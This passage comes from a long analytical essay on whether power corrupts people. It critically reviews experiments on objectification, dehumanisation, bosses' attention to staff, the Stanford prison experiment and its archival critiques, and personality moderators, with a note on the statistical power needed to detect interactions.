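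Gruenfeld and her colleagues had suggested that power activates the approach system, which makes useful things, including useful people, more attractive. If that explained the questionnaire scores, people thinking about their bosses should have scored lower on objectification than people thinking about their peers, because the writing task had made them feel less powerful. Those thinking about their bosses in the other half of each sample also said they would be less ready to speak first in a meeting. But objectification scores were higher among people thinking about their bosses than among those thinking about their peers.

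Schaerer and colleagues attribute this to why people enter unequal relationships. A supervisor needs an analyst's skills to finish a project, and the analyst needs the supervisor to earn a salary. Each is in the relationship to get something from the other, while peers have less reason to think of each other in terms of what they can get.

A simpler possibility is that the participants described their relationships accurately. Random assignment determined which kind of work partner they described, but it didn't give them power over anyone. Someone asked to describe a peer may well have picked an office friend. And a manager who says she contacts her assistant mainly when she needs something may only be describing the assistant's job. So the scores don't show that having power over a person changed how anyone saw that person.

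The experiments with useful and less useful people are better evidence for that claim, because they tested how much usefulness mattered to participants. Both sets of results could be right. People at either end of a hierarchy may see the relationship as a means to an end, while those with power are more inclined to seek out useful people.

### Power and human traits

People can use someone as a means without thinking of them as less than human. *Gratitude Heals*, a 2025 paper on the pain of being objectified, treats instrumentality as the core of objectification and distinguishes it from dehumanisation, which means denying people human qualities by likening them to machines or animals.

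Gwinn, Judd and Park (2013), in *Less power = less human?*, tested whether power leads people to dehumanise others. They randomly assigned about 300 psychology students to roles in two experiments. In the first, an assistant read job applications and listed each applicant's strengths and weaknesses, and a manager used the list to decide whom to hire. In the second, an allocator proposed how to split some money with a recipient. If the recipient refused, neither got anything.

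The students in each pair then rated each other on 40 traits. Some were traits that people consider more or less unique to humans, such as being ambitious, imaginative, frivolous or insecure. Others, such as being friendly, timid or passive, could also describe a pet. In both experiments, students in the powerful role attributed fewer uniquely human traits to their partners than their partners attributed to them.

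The uniquely human traits include faults, so a low score on them is not necessarily an insult. For example, a manager may find her assistant friendly but not especially ambitious and still like him very much.

Gwinn also acknowledged, in the University of Colorado Boulder's *More power leads to more dehumanization, says CU-Boulder study*, that it is unclear whether the powerful students rated their partners as less human than they normally would or the less powerful students rated theirs as more human. *The Impact of Power on Humanity*, a 2015 article, gives some reason to suspect the second. It reports that people without power saw themselves as less human, so they may have seen powerful people as more human by comparison.

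The roles could also explain the ratings. A manager who chooses between applicants has more chances to seem ambitious than an assistant who compiles a list. An allocator has to come up with an offer, while the recipient can only say yes or no. So the partners might have been describing fairly accurately what they had just seen each other do.

In two studies for a doctoral thesis, Devin Johnson (2023) used a blunter measure, asking people openly how evolved they consider various social groups. Power made no difference to the ratings in either study. In one of them, Johnson measured only how powerful respondents felt, and they rated groups in general, not people under their control. So the thesis does not refute Gwinn and colleagues, but it does not support the idea that feeling powerful makes people regard others as subhuman.

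### Do bosses know their staff as individuals?

In *Controlling other people*, the psychologist Susan Fiske (1993) argued that powerholders also pay less attention to their subordinates and so rely more on stereotypes. They don't need to pay attention, because their own success doesn't depend on any one subordinate. They often can't, because a boss has many employees to keep track of, while each employee usually has one boss. And those who like to dominate may not want to. Fiske added that stereotypes help justify the existing hierarchy, so power and stereotyping reinforce each other.

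Overbeck and Park (2001), in *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, doubted that this was normal. They argued that a boss who knows nothing about her staff will probably do her job badly and may lose it. They also criticised the evidence. In one experiment, Goodwin and colleagues gave some participants a 30 per cent say in choosing high-school interns, then timed how long they spent reading information that did or didn't fit a stereotype of Hispanic people. The applicants existed only as files, and someone who reads a sentence for longer doesn't necessarily believe it.

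Overbeck and Park designed an email role-play in which participants had to deal with the people they judged. They randomly assigned 82 students to play professors or students, and each exchanged emails with four correspondents in the opposite role, whose replies all came from a computer. A professor might receive a request for a meeting and decide whether to grant it, while a student made the request and waited for an answer. Each correspondent had a consistent personality, such as irresponsible or rigid, and the emails contained the same facts whichever role the participant played. Some facts concerned the request, such as having left an assignment until the last minute. Others were irrelevant, such as having once played on the amateur golf circuit.

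Professors remembered far more about their students than students remembered about their professors. The professors were also better at saying who had written what and at recognising each person's character.

The students may have enjoyed playing professors, or the professors may have had to think harder about the emails because they were making the decisions. Overbeck and Park therefore ran a second experiment in which 84 students played judges and attorneys, roles none of them had ever held. The judges still did better, even though the attorneys also had to think about each judge's reply in order to summarise it and say what they would do next.

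In a third experiment, with 86 participants, the judges also had to answer memos about running the court, such as one on whether to move all family cases to Tuesdays and Thursdays after a colleague retired. The attorneys read and summarised the same memos but made no decisions. This time judges and attorneys were about equally good at saying who had written what.

The table converts the scores for relevant facts into percentages, because the third experiment used half as many emails.

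| Experiment | Recalled, powerful | Recalled, powerless | Matched to sender, powerful | Matched to sender, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors and students | 48% | 13% | 71% | 39% |
| Judges and attorneys | 45% | 21% | 70% | 52% |
| Judges and attorneys, with memos | 78% | 59% | 86% | 85% |

Overbeck and Park concluded that responsibility for the organisation had drawn the judges' attention away from the attorneys. The judges did say they gave 47 per cent of their concern to the memos, compared with 36 per cent for the attorneys. But the judges scored higher at matching facts to people than in the second experiment. They lost their advantage over the attorneys because the attorneys improved much more.

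The third experiment had three correspondents instead of four, and each sent two emails instead of three. With so little to keep track of, both groups scored close to perfect, which left little room for a difference between them. A fair test would have needed another group of judges and attorneys with the same six emails and no memos. The attorneys did do better on one measure, judging which correspondents resembled each other.

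Overbeck and Park have better evidence that the content of the extra work matters. In a further study, they had participants rehearse a string of digits, which kept them mentally busy but had nothing to do with running an organisation. The powerful participants kept nearly all of their advantage, so being busy alone did not make them lose track of people, at least at that level of difficulty.

The third experiment also weakens the case for treating short reading times as evidence of neglect. Judges spent less than half as long on each email as attorneys did, yet they remembered more of its contents.

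### Attention follows the goal

These results are compatible with the view that power makes people attend to whatever serves their goal, but they conflict with a general rule that powerholders ignore their subordinates. A professor answering students' requests needs to know about the students, and a judge reorganising the court's timetable also needs to know about the timetable. Fiske's first reason for inattention, that bosses don't need to pay attention, applies only where the boss can do the job without knowing much about the staff.

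Overbeck and Park (2006) tested the role of goals more directly in *Powerful perceivers, powerless objects*. They told some powerholders to look after people's well-being and others to raise overall performance. Those responsible for well-being treated people more considerately. This fits Guinote's argument that power makes people pursue their active goal more single-mindedly.

It also means that attentive bosses may still see people as tools. In the first email experiment, professors recalled 5.76 of the 12 relevant facts and students only 1.59. For irrelevant facts such as the golf, the averages were 2.43 and 1.49, not a significant difference. The professors remembered mainly what they needed for the job. However, when they saw the irrelevant facts again, they were better than the students at saying whom each one was about, so their attention wasn't limited to what was useful.

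Knowing someone well does not guarantee fair treatment either. Fiske used two American lawsuits to illustrate her theory, but Overbeck and Park think only one of them fits. At Jacksonville Shipyards, a female welder sued over a workplace hostile to women, where her superiors apparently saw her as a stereotype rather than a colleague. But Ann Hopkins's superiors at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse knew what she was like and objected that she wasn't feminine enough. Closer attention would not have helped her, because they expected her to conform to the stereotype.

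Overbeck and Park suggest that bosses in schools and law firms will know their staff better than bosses in factories, where workers may seem interchangeable. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not compare real workplaces. Their participants also had no careers at stake or budgets to meet, and some may have tried to act like a good professor or a conscientious judge. In a pilot study, participants whose power the researchers emphasised more strongly felt more responsible for meeting their subordinates' needs, which suggests that students, at least, associate authority with duty.

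Researchers also know little about whether powerholders treat subordinates differently from anyone else who could be useful. A chief executive seeking a merger, for example, may see other chief executives as tools as readily as she sees her assistant that way. *Rival or comrade?* (Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 279 experiments on how power affects dealings with others. In 58 per cent, the experimenters set the participant's power but not the other person's. Only three experiments looked at powerful people dealing with each other.

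### When is it wrong to use people?

Philosophers have mostly regarded objectification as a moral problem. Belmi and Schroeder's *Objectification at Work* quotes Kant's definition of it as lowering a person "to the status of an object". But Kant's rule forbids treating people merely as a means, so a passenger may use a taxi driver to get to the station if the passenger also respects the driver as a person with purposes of his own.

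Psychologists generally define objectification more broadly, in a way that covers a great deal of ordinary cooperation. Anyone who draws up a rota or picks a team, for example, has to think about what people can do. Orehek and Weaverling's *On the Nature of Objectification* explains objectification through the same psychology that governs any choice of means to a goal. Gruenfeld herself told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that objectification is "what makes organizations work". Belmi and Schroeder found that people objectify others more at work than outside it, even when the others are their peers.

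A high score on the questionnaire is therefore not always a sign of corruption. Employees hold the same attitude towards their bosses just as strongly, so it is hardly unique to the powerful. But bosses have more power to act on it. A boss who thinks of an employee as a pair of hands may be able to make her work over Christmas, while she can't make him do so even if she thinks of him as a source of income. Gruenfeld acknowledged that subordinates sometimes have to go along with a powerful person's goals against their own interests.

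Philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of the forms of objectification helps to separate harmless cases from harmful ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification*, the list includes treating a person as a tool, as property, or as a being whose feelings need not count. A courier dispatcher who sends the nearest driver is using him as a tool. If she sends him after he has told her he is too tired to drive safely, she is also disregarding his feelings and his safety, which is much worse.

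Employees may feel this difference themselves. *Validation of a Perception of Objectification in the Workplace Short Scale (POWS)* found that seeing oneself as comparable to an instrument or machine was associated with a tendency to deny one's own mental qualities, the harm it measured, but seeing oneself as a means of serving others was not. This fits the common experience that people like to be useful but resent being replaceable. However, it is a correlation from a single study, and people who already felt mindless at work might have been more likely to compare themselves to machines.

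In the doctoral thesis *Objectification at work*, Zhang reviewed research on how objectification affects its targets and concluded that it frustrates their needs for control, belonging and self-esteem. This is evidence that being objectified harms people, but it doesn't show that power leads people to objectify others.

To show that, researchers would need to look at how powerholders treat useful people whose interests conflict with the powerholders' goals, and how they treat people who are no use to them. Leila's preference for the rude expert is harmless in itself. But she would be exploiting him if she kept him at work every evening because he couldn't afford to refuse, and she would be neglecting the kind novice if she overlooked the novice's illness because the novice had nothing to offer her.

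An experiment could randomly assign some participants to lead one skilled and one unskilled worker, each of whom would ask for a rest that would reduce the group's earnings. Other participants would receive the same requests from partners with equal power. If the leaders refused more often than these participants, even after learning that a worker was unwell, power would have made them worse, which their preference for skilled workers alone does not show.

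## What does the Stanford prison experiment show about power?

Participants in the Stanford prison experiment, unlike those in the experiments described so far, controlled people who were visibly suffering. In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and two graduate students, Craig Haney and Curtis Banks, turned a basement corridor at Stanford University into a mock prison, with students as guards and prisoners. They planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped after six days because guards were humiliating prisoners and several prisoners had broken down. Most introductory psychology textbooks cover the study, usually as evidence that ordinary people become cruel in a powerful role.

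### Six days in a basement

For *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* (1973), Haney, Banks and Zimbardo advertised in a newspaper for men to join a study of "prison life" at $15 a day. Seventy-five replied. The researchers used questionnaires and interviews to pick the 24 who seemed most stable, most mature and least involved in antisocial behaviour, then randomly assigned half to be guards and half to be prisoners. Three reserves did not take part, which left eleven guards and ten prisoners.

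Local police arrested the prisoners at their homes. At the mock prison they had to strip, and the staff sprayed them with deodorant as if to kill lice. The prisoners wore numbered smocks without underclothes, a chain around one ankle and a nylon stocking over their hair. The guards wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses and carried wooden batons. They worked eight-hour shifts in teams of three and then went home, while the prisoners stayed day and night.

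The researchers forbade physical punishment. The guards instead insulted the prisoners, shut some of them in an unlit closet two feet square, and treated sleeping, eating and using the toilet as privileges that prisoners had to earn. Roll-calls grew from ten minutes to several hours. In 25 videotaped incidents, guards made 27 of the 32 threats and 61 of the 67 insults. The researchers acknowledged that they tended to film dramatic events, so these incidents probably make the prison look more hostile than it usually was. In the worst episode, the guards on one shift made prisoners simulate sodomy, as Zimbardo described in *Statement from Philip Zimbardo*, a 2018 reply to his critics.

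Five prisoners left early. Four had cried, become enraged or felt acute anxiety, and one had a rash that the researchers thought was psychosomatic. Most of the guards seemed unhappy that the study was ending. One said afterwards that power "can be a great pleasure", and another was struck by how little he had felt for the prisoners.

These remarks fit Kipnis's idea that people who control others come to care less about them. Kipnis also expected people with power to think better of themselves, but in interviews the guards expressed nearly as much negative self-regard as most of the prisoners did.

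The guards also differed from one another. The researchers judged that at least a third had become far more aggressive than anyone would expect in a simulation. Others were strict but kept to the rules, and a few hardly used their authority. The evening shift gave commands at more than twice the rate of the other two shifts.

### Was the role enough?

Haney and colleagues concluded that the prison situation was enough to produce the cruelty. They wrote that the guards' aggression had become "a 'natural' consequence of being in the uniform of a 'guard'" and asserting the power that came with it. They argued that personality could not explain the aggression, because they had assigned the guards at random and the tests they gave beforehand did not predict which guards would be harsh.

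The personality tests are weak evidence because there were only eleven guards. With so few, a correlation between a personality score and harshness would have to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a trait that mattered a good deal.

Participants were randomly assigned to be guards or prisoners, so something about the roles caused the two groups to behave differently. But the groups were treated differently in almost every way, including clothing, sleep, freedom to go home and what the staff told them. The researchers had no neutral group, and no second group of guards with a different briefing, so they could not tell which of these differences mattered.

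Taken literally, the claim that the role was sufficient to make people cruel is also false, because some guards were not cruel. Power could still make cruelty much more likely, but the study supports that claim only if the guards became cruel without encouragement. Haney and colleagues wrote that neither the guards nor the prisoners had any specific training, and that they had told the guards only to keep reasonable order, without saying how.

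### What the staff told the guards

French researcher Thibault Le Texier examined Zimbardo's archive at Stanford and published his findings in a 2018 book and a 2019 article. He found a term paper by David Jaffe, the undergraduate who acted as the prison's warden. According to Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* (2025), Jaffe and two classmates had set up a mock prison in their dormitory in the spring before the experiment, with a daily schedule and a list of rules.

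Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* (2019), used Le Texier's discoveries to argue that the staff had led the guards towards cruelty. Eleven of the 17 rules at Stanford were copied from Jaffe's, and most of the rest were adapted from them. According to the 1973 report, the guards and the warden had developed the rules. A footnote thanked Jaffe for having "pre-tested some of the variables", but few readers would have guessed from this that he had already written most of the rules.

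The day before the prisoners arrived, Zimbardo told the guards that they could make prisoners feel bored, afraid and powerless. Jaffe then held a five- or six-hour session in which he told them to give orders rather than make requests. When a guard worried that "some of these sadisms" might cause problems, Jaffe replied that the staff could quickly get prisoners to the student health centre. One recruit withdrew because he expected too much harassment.

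The coaching continued after the prisoners arrived. One guard reported that after the guards had been lenient on Tuesday, Jaffe or Zimbardo told him to be hard on Wednesday. Another wrote to Zimbardo that Jaffe had given the guards "very good sado-creative ideas", and described how Jaffe had them blow whistles outside the cells in the middle of the night.

The archive also contains an 18-minute recording of Jaffe with a reluctant guard, whom In-Mind's *Doing ill for 'the greater good'* identifies as John Mark. Jaffe said every guard had to be a "tough guard" and that the experiment would fall apart if the guards fell apart. Mark answered that, if it were up to him, he would do nothing and let things cool off. Jaffe then argued that the results could help bring about prison reform. Mark never became cruel, but he later recalled that the meeting had left him in a weak position to challenge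 guards who were cruel.

Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi argued in 1975 that the guards' behaviour was largely a demand effect, meaning that the guards acted as they thought the experimenters wanted. The archive strengthens their case because it shows that the experimenters told the guards what they wanted.

Haney and colleagues accepted that such demands had some influence, but pointed to what guards did when they thought nobody was watching. Harassment was often worse out of range of the recording equipment, such as on the way to the toilet. One guard kept a prisoner in the closet overnight and tried to hide this from the researchers because he thought they were too soft, so he was clearly not just trying to please them. However, someone who starts being harsh because his superiors encourage it may come to enjoy it, so the guard's hidden harshness doesn't show that he would have started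 on his own.

### Which criticisms did Zimbardo answer?

In his 2018 statement, Zimbardo argued that Jaffe's request was mild compared with the pressure real wardens put on their staff. He is probably right, and the point helps defend the mock prison's realism. But he also concedes by it that pressure from above was part of the situation, so the guards' behaviour can't show what power does without it.

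He also said that the staff gave no formal or detailed instructions on how to be an effective guard, which is hard to believe given Jaffe's long briefing and the guards' own reports. The same passage refers to "the training of guards", although the 1973 report said there had been no specific training.

Zimbardo's account of the timing is a better defence. He wrote that no guard was domineering during the first two shifts, even after the coaching. Guards became much tougher on the second day, when the prisoners rebelled and one guard declared them dangerous. If he was right, neither coaching nor power was enough by itself to make the guards cruel, since they had both from the start. His account suggests the guards' sense of threat also mattered.

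Zimbardo's other argument about coaching was that the cruel guards must have acted on their own initiative, because some guards stayed kind throughout. But if this difference between guards shows that the instructions did not determine their behaviour, it also shows that the role did not, contrary to his own explanation.

The harshest guard, Dave Eshelman, said that he had modelled himself on the warden in the film *Cool Hand Luke*. Zimbardo replied that what Eshelman did to the prisoners went far beyond playing a tough guard. That is a good reason to reject the claim that the acting made the abuse harmless, but it does not explain why Eshelman abused the prisoners.

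The remaining criticisms have less to do with power. Doug Korpi, a former prisoner, said he had faked his breakdown, but Zimbardo pointed out that Korpi had earlier called his time in the prison the most upsetting experience of his life. Zimbardo also denied that the study's prison consultant had written a newspaper article attacking it, and denied publishing early reports outside peer-reviewed journals to avoid rejection. Even if he was right on all three points, that would not show why the guards behaved as they did.

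Zimbardo and Haney defended the study again in 2020. Le Texier replied in *The SPE Remains Debunked* (2020), which *American Psychologist* rejected because its editors thought it added little and disliked its tone. The dispute continued after Zimbardo died in October 2024. In *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, Perry (2025) introduced an English translation of Le Texier's book and asked how such a flawed study had become so influential. Two months later, Retraction Watch published a guest post on whether the study should stand. Both articles draw on Le Texier's archival research.

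### Who volunteers for a prison?

Students who answer an advertisement about prison life may be unusual to begin with. For *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed almost the same advertisement as the original experiment in student newspapers, offering $70 a day to allow for inflation. A second version left out the words "of prison life". Applicants filled in questionnaires but never entered a mock prison.

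People who answered the prison advertisement scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and the wish for some groups to dominate others, and lower on empathy and altruism.

An earlier draft, Carnahan and McFarland's *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, reveals a weakness in the method. Each advertisement ran at a different set of three universities in Kentucky and Tennessee. The researchers matched the two sets by type of university and total size and randomly chose which set got which advertisement. But with only two sets, differences between the campuses could explain some of the difference between applicants.

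Carnahan and McFarland acknowledged that it is also unclear how far the result applies to 1971. The Stanford guards and prisoners scored, on average, close to the mean for men on a general personality inventory that included empathy, which is some evidence that the volunteers were ordinary. But the inventory did not measure aggression, and the 1973 report did not compare the volunteers' authoritarianism or Machiavellianism with other students'.

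The guards and prisoners came from the same pool of volunteers, so self-selection can't explain why they behaved differently. But it could explain why so many of the guards misused their power. If aggressive men were more likely to volunteer, the same role might have had less effect on a random sample of students.

Haney and Zimbardo criticised the recruitment study in 2009. McFarland and Carnahan (2009) responded in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, arguing that personality affects which situations people choose and which ones others choose them for.

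### Other mock prisons

A better way to separate the effects of power from those of coaching is to vary the guards' instructions. In 1979 the Australian researchers Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams ran mock prisons under different regimes, with non-convict volunteers. According to Haslam and colleagues, guards in one regime had authoritarian instructions, while guards in the others had democratic or participatory ones. Only the authoritarian regime produced hostility like that at Stanford.

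Zimbardo cited the same study as support, because the Australians concluded that hostility came mainly from the prison regime and not from the personalities of the people in it. He was right that this finding favours the situation over personality. But the study also suggests that guards can hold authority without becoming cruel, which counts against the claim that the role alone makes them cruel. However, prisoners who take part in decisions depend less on their guards, so the gentler regimes may have reduced the guards' power as well as changing their instructions.

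*Revisiting the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Bartels, Fischer and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of the guards' briefing in two studies. Guards who heard an orientation with the suggestive language used at Stanford gave more hostile and oppressive responses than guards who heard only basic information. This is direct evidence that the briefing could have made the Stanford guards harsher, but it does not show how much of their conduct in 1971 the briefing explains.

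Stephen Reicher and Alex Haslam, who helped write the 2019 analysis, had earlier run their own mock prison, which the BBC filmed and broadcast in 2002. They published their results in 2006. They forbade violence but otherwise gave the guards no direct instructions about how to behave. The guards did not embrace their role and showed no inclination to be cruel. The prisoners came to dominate them, several guards quit, and the guards' regime collapsed.

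| Mock prison | What guards heard | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Create fear and powerlessness, give orders, be tough | At least a third of the guards became very aggressive |
| Australian, authoritarian | Authoritarian instructions | Hostility similar to Stanford's |
| Australian, other regimes | Democratic or participatory instructions | No comparable hostility |
| BBC | No guidance beyond a ban on violence | Guards were not cruel and lost control |

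Zimbardo objected that the BBC study was reality television. Its participants wore microphones and knew that their families and colleagues would see them, and the researchers often intervened. The objection is serious because people who expect an audience have good reason to behave well. The guards at Stanford also knew they were in a study, but the cameras and microphones were out of sight and nobody had told them they would be on television.

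The BBC guards also had too little control over the prisoners to test Kipnis's theory. One of the prisoners, Philip Bimpson, told Zimbardo that the prisoners had won because they organised themselves faster than the guards. The study shows that giving people a guard's title does not reliably make them tyrants, but not what the same guards would have done if the prisoners had obeyed them.

In September 2018, Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues (2018) issued a joint statement with Haslam and Reicher that called both prison studies valid. The disagreement continued, and less than a year later Haslam and Reicher published their analysis of the recording.

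### Harm for a good cause

Haslam and colleagues explain the cruelty at Stanford differently. They argue that people harm others when they identify with a group and its leaders, consider its cause noble, and believe that the cause requires the harm. On this account, power enables people to be cruel for the sake of a cause they believe in.

They find all of this in Jaffe's conversation with Mark. Jaffe presented the two of them as fellow critics of a rotten prison system. He said the study could expose the system only if guards behaved like real guards. In effect, he asked Mark to be harsh to prisoners for a week to help prisoners everywhere.

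The explanation accounts for behavior that instructions alone do not. A guard who shares the researchers' aims will try to work out what they want and find ways to provide it, which could explain why guards invented humiliations nobody had suggested. It also allows for differences between guards. Mark, for example, did not accept that the cause required cruelty. Another guard wrote that he had felt the experiment was important and that the guards had to act something like guards for it to be useful.

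Research on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s offers further support. In those experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. In later versions, Haslam and Reicher found that participants were more willing to follow harmful instructions when they identified with the experimenter and the science he represented. These studies had more participants and better controls than the Stanford experiment.

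Haslam and colleagues also quote a 1943 speech in which Heinrich Himmler told SS officers that they were exterminating the Jews out of love for their own people. The speech shows that leaders use this kind of argument for mass murder as well as mock prisons, but it can't show whether the argument motivated the officers.

There is much stronger evidence that the staff encouraged the guards than that they did so by creating a shared identity. Haslam and colleagues count 57 uses of "we", "our" and "us" in the recording, about one in every 30 words, and treat them as a sign that Jaffe was building a common group. But in some of the lines they quote, such as "We noticed this morning that you weren't really lending a hand", "we" means the staff and excludes Mark. The appeal to Mark also failed, and this is the only meeting with a guard that was recorded in full.

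This explanation does not fit some of the guards' behaviour well. The guard who hid a prisoner's punishment from the researchers was not obviously serving them, and the one who called power a great pleasure does not seem to have found his role an unpleasant duty to science. Haslam and colleagues accept that the study was too small and too poorly controlled to prove that leadership caused the cruelty, and that some guards might have been cruel anyway.

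### What remains usable

To isolate the effect of power, Zimbardo would have needed uncoached guards, and coached students who had no control over anyone. He had neither, so the experiment does not measure how much power changes a person and should not count as evidence that control alone makes people cruel.

The experiment does show that students who passed a screening for stability can humiliate their peers within days when they have almost complete control over them and their superiors want them to be tough. In 2018 Zimbardo called the study a cautionary tale about what might happen to people who underestimate how much roles and outside pressure can influence them. The evidence supports this claim, which is much weaker than the one he made in 1973.

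The most useful observations may be about the milder guards. The most hostile guard on each shift tended to take charge, the others copied him, and guards came to see gentleness as weakness. No guard ever stopped a colleague from mistreating a prisoner. One said that when something bothered him, he usually walked out and took another duty. Most laboratory experiments on power would miss this behaviour because they give each powerholder a target but no colleagues.

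## Whom does power make worse, and whom does it make better?

John Mark and Dave Eshelman were both guards in the Stanford prison experiment, but only Eshelman abused the prisoners. Power may have changed Eshelman but not Mark, or it may only have freed each man to do what he was already inclined to do. Kipnis held that power changes people because those who get others to obey come to think less of them. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* argues instead that power reveals character.

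The two views suggest different remedies. If running a ward makes managers callous, a hospital should limit how long they hold the job or how much control it gives them. If the job only reveals callousness they already had, the hospital should choose its managers more carefully.

### Does power change people or reveal them?

Nautilus describes several experiments in which powerful people were less constrained by their surroundings. In one, students drew an alien creature, some after seeing an example with wings. The example made students who felt powerless more likely to draw wings but had no effect on those who felt powerful. In another, people who felt powerful were more likely to move or unplug a fan that was blowing on them. In a third, students who led a pair expressed their true feelings and attitudes more than their subordinates did.

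None of this concerns moral character. Someone who unplugs a fan shows only that he dislikes the draught. But the third experiment suggests that a good test needs to measure what people are like before they get power. Without that measure, the claim that power reveals character can't be disproved, because people can describe whatever a leader does as his true self afterwards.

Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, allow that power may both change people and free them to express themselves. Character can't fully explain the change in Strickland's supervisors, who came to distrust whichever worker Strickland had made them watch more closely. A suspicious supervisor might have distrusted that worker more than a trusting one would, but no trait of the supervisor's determined which worker it was. Change and self-expression may also occur in the same person. The University of Melbourne's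 *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports that power made people feel more entitled, but chiefly those who most wanted power.

### Communal people and moral people

In *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (2001), Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh chose students whose attitudes to relationships they had already measured. Communal people respond to others' needs without keeping count, while exchange-oriented people give expecting something comparable in return.

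In one of their experiments, each student sat in a professor's office, in either the professor's chair or the visitor's. The student then chose which of ten exercises to do, leaving the rest for another participant who was supposedly late. In the professor's chair, communal students took on more of the work, while exchange-oriented students left more of it to the other person. The researchers proposed that communal people associate power with responsibility and exchange-oriented people associate it with self-interest, so sitting in the professor's chair prompted different goals in the two groups. This fits Guinote's view that power strengthens whatever goal is active.

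However, students in both chairs could divide the work as they liked, so they had the same control over the absent participant. The professor's chair only reminded the students who sat in it of power. The experiment shows that such a reminder can push different people in opposite directions, but it doesn't show that actually being in command has this effect.

DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, measured moral identity, which is how central qualities such as fairness and compassion are to a person's self-image. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly.

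The researchers traced the difference to moral awareness, which is noticing that a decision has a moral side. Feeling powerful increased it in people with a strong moral identity and reduced it in the others. This complicates the idea that power reveals character. Someone who knowingly takes more than his share because nobody can stop him has only lost a restraint, but if he no longer notices that the division is unfair, he has changed, at least for the moment, even if his earlier character determined the direction of the change.

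We can be less sure that moral identity itself made the difference. The researchers could not assign it at random, and people who call fairness central to who they are may also differ from others in many other ways, such as caring more about being seen to be fair. Zhu, He and Sun's meta-analysis found that power increased helping and giving when other people could see the behaviour, so concern for reputation could produce some of the same pattern.

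### What an average can hide

Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of power depends on something else, such as a trait. Suppose team leaders each divide ten hours of dull work with a colleague, and half the leaders are communal and half exchange-oriented. The table shows how many hours they might take on themselves.

| Leaders | Without power | With power |
|---|---|---|
| Communal | 5 | 6 |
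| Exchange-oriented | 5 | 4 |
| All | 5 | 5 |

Power made half of these leaders worse and the other half better by the same amount, so its average effect here is zero. The interaction is the difference between the two changes, +1 and −1 hour, or two hours.

The average also depends on who takes part. If 80 of every 100 leaders were exchange-oriented, the powerful would take only 4.4 hours on average, and a researcher would conclude that power makes people selfish. A researcher who recruited mostly communal leaders would conclude the opposite from equally accurate data. This is why it matters whether business students are unusually ready to use power, as MacLellan worried they might be.

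Zhu and colleagues found no average effect of power on helping, giving and cooperating, which could therefore mean that opposite changes cancelled out or that power changed hardly anyone. One way to tell is to compare how much people vary with and without power. If the hours leaders take have a standard deviation of 2 when they lack power, opposite shifts of one hour would raise it to about 2.2 among the powerful, while a uniform lack of effect would leave it at 2. Such a small difference is hard to detect without a large sample, and a wider spread would not show which trait was responsible.

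Measuring the trait beforehand is the better method, but it takes far more people than most experiments have. An interaction compares two differences, each estimated from only part of the sample, so chance affects it more. Suppose power makes communal people more generous by 0.3 standard deviations and exchange-oriented people less generous by the same amount. An experiment with 100 participants, split equally among the four combinations of type and power, would find a significant interaction only about one time in three. It would need roughly 350 participants to find it four times in five. If power affected only one of the two types, the experiment would need about 1,400.

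This makes false positives a particular problem. Suppose researchers run 100 experiments of the smaller size, each testing a different interaction, and 20 of the interactions are real. They will detect about six of those, and chance will make about four of the other 80 look significant. About four in ten of their discoveries will therefore be false, even if every researcher is careful and honest.

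Researchers also have many traits to choose from. *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?* (Tost, 2015) lists eight that might make powerful people more or less responsive to others, including moral identity, the need to belong and the wish to dominate. Other researchers have since studied agreeableness and testosterone. If none of eight unrelated traits mattered, a researcher who tested them all would still have a one-in-three chance of at least one significant result. The reversals that Chen and DeCelles found are plausible and resemble each other, which counts in their favour, but they are less certain than an effect that a large replication has confirmed.

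### Power without respect

Fast and colleagues tested whether the effect of power depends on status. In their experiment, students chose activities that a partner had to do for a chance at $50. The options were the five activities that 58 other students had rated most degrading and the five they had rated least degrading. Powerful participants whose job other students supposedly looked down on chose an average of 1.12 of the five degrading activities, while those with an admired job chose 0.67, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

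Status made no significant difference among the less powerful participants, and powerful participants with an admired job were not significantly more degrading than those with less power. In this experiment, power made people crueller only when it was combined with low status.

Fast and his colleagues argue that being looked down on hurts, and that humiliating someone else may restore a person's sense of worth. Power then removes the reason to hold back. A less powerful participant might feel equally resentful but hold back because he risked losing his place in the prize draw. The researchers did not measure resentment or self-worth, and they acknowledged that other motives could be at work, such as a wish to see the world as balanced and just.

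The experiment's design may also explain the result. Low-status participants were "Workers", who checked for typing errors, and high-status participants were "Idea Producers". Each participant's partner apparently held the other job, since the researchers checked their manipulation by asking whose role people admired more. If so, powerful Workers were giving orders to someone of higher status. They may have enjoyed bringing that person down, and might have treated another Worker well. An airport guard searching a company director is in that situation, but a prison guard usually isn't, because most people respect prisoners even less than guards.

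The researchers nonetheless suggested that low status contributed to the abuse at Stanford and to American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. They wrote that the Stanford guards may have felt that the prisoners did not respect them. Zimbardo's account offers some support, since he reported that the guards became much tougher after the prisoners rebelled. But fear could also explain that change, and nobody measured how respected the guards felt.

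The evidence for the interaction is moderate, since it was significant at the 3 per cent level, not far below the usual 5 per cent threshold. Even people in the harshest group chose only about one degrading activity each.

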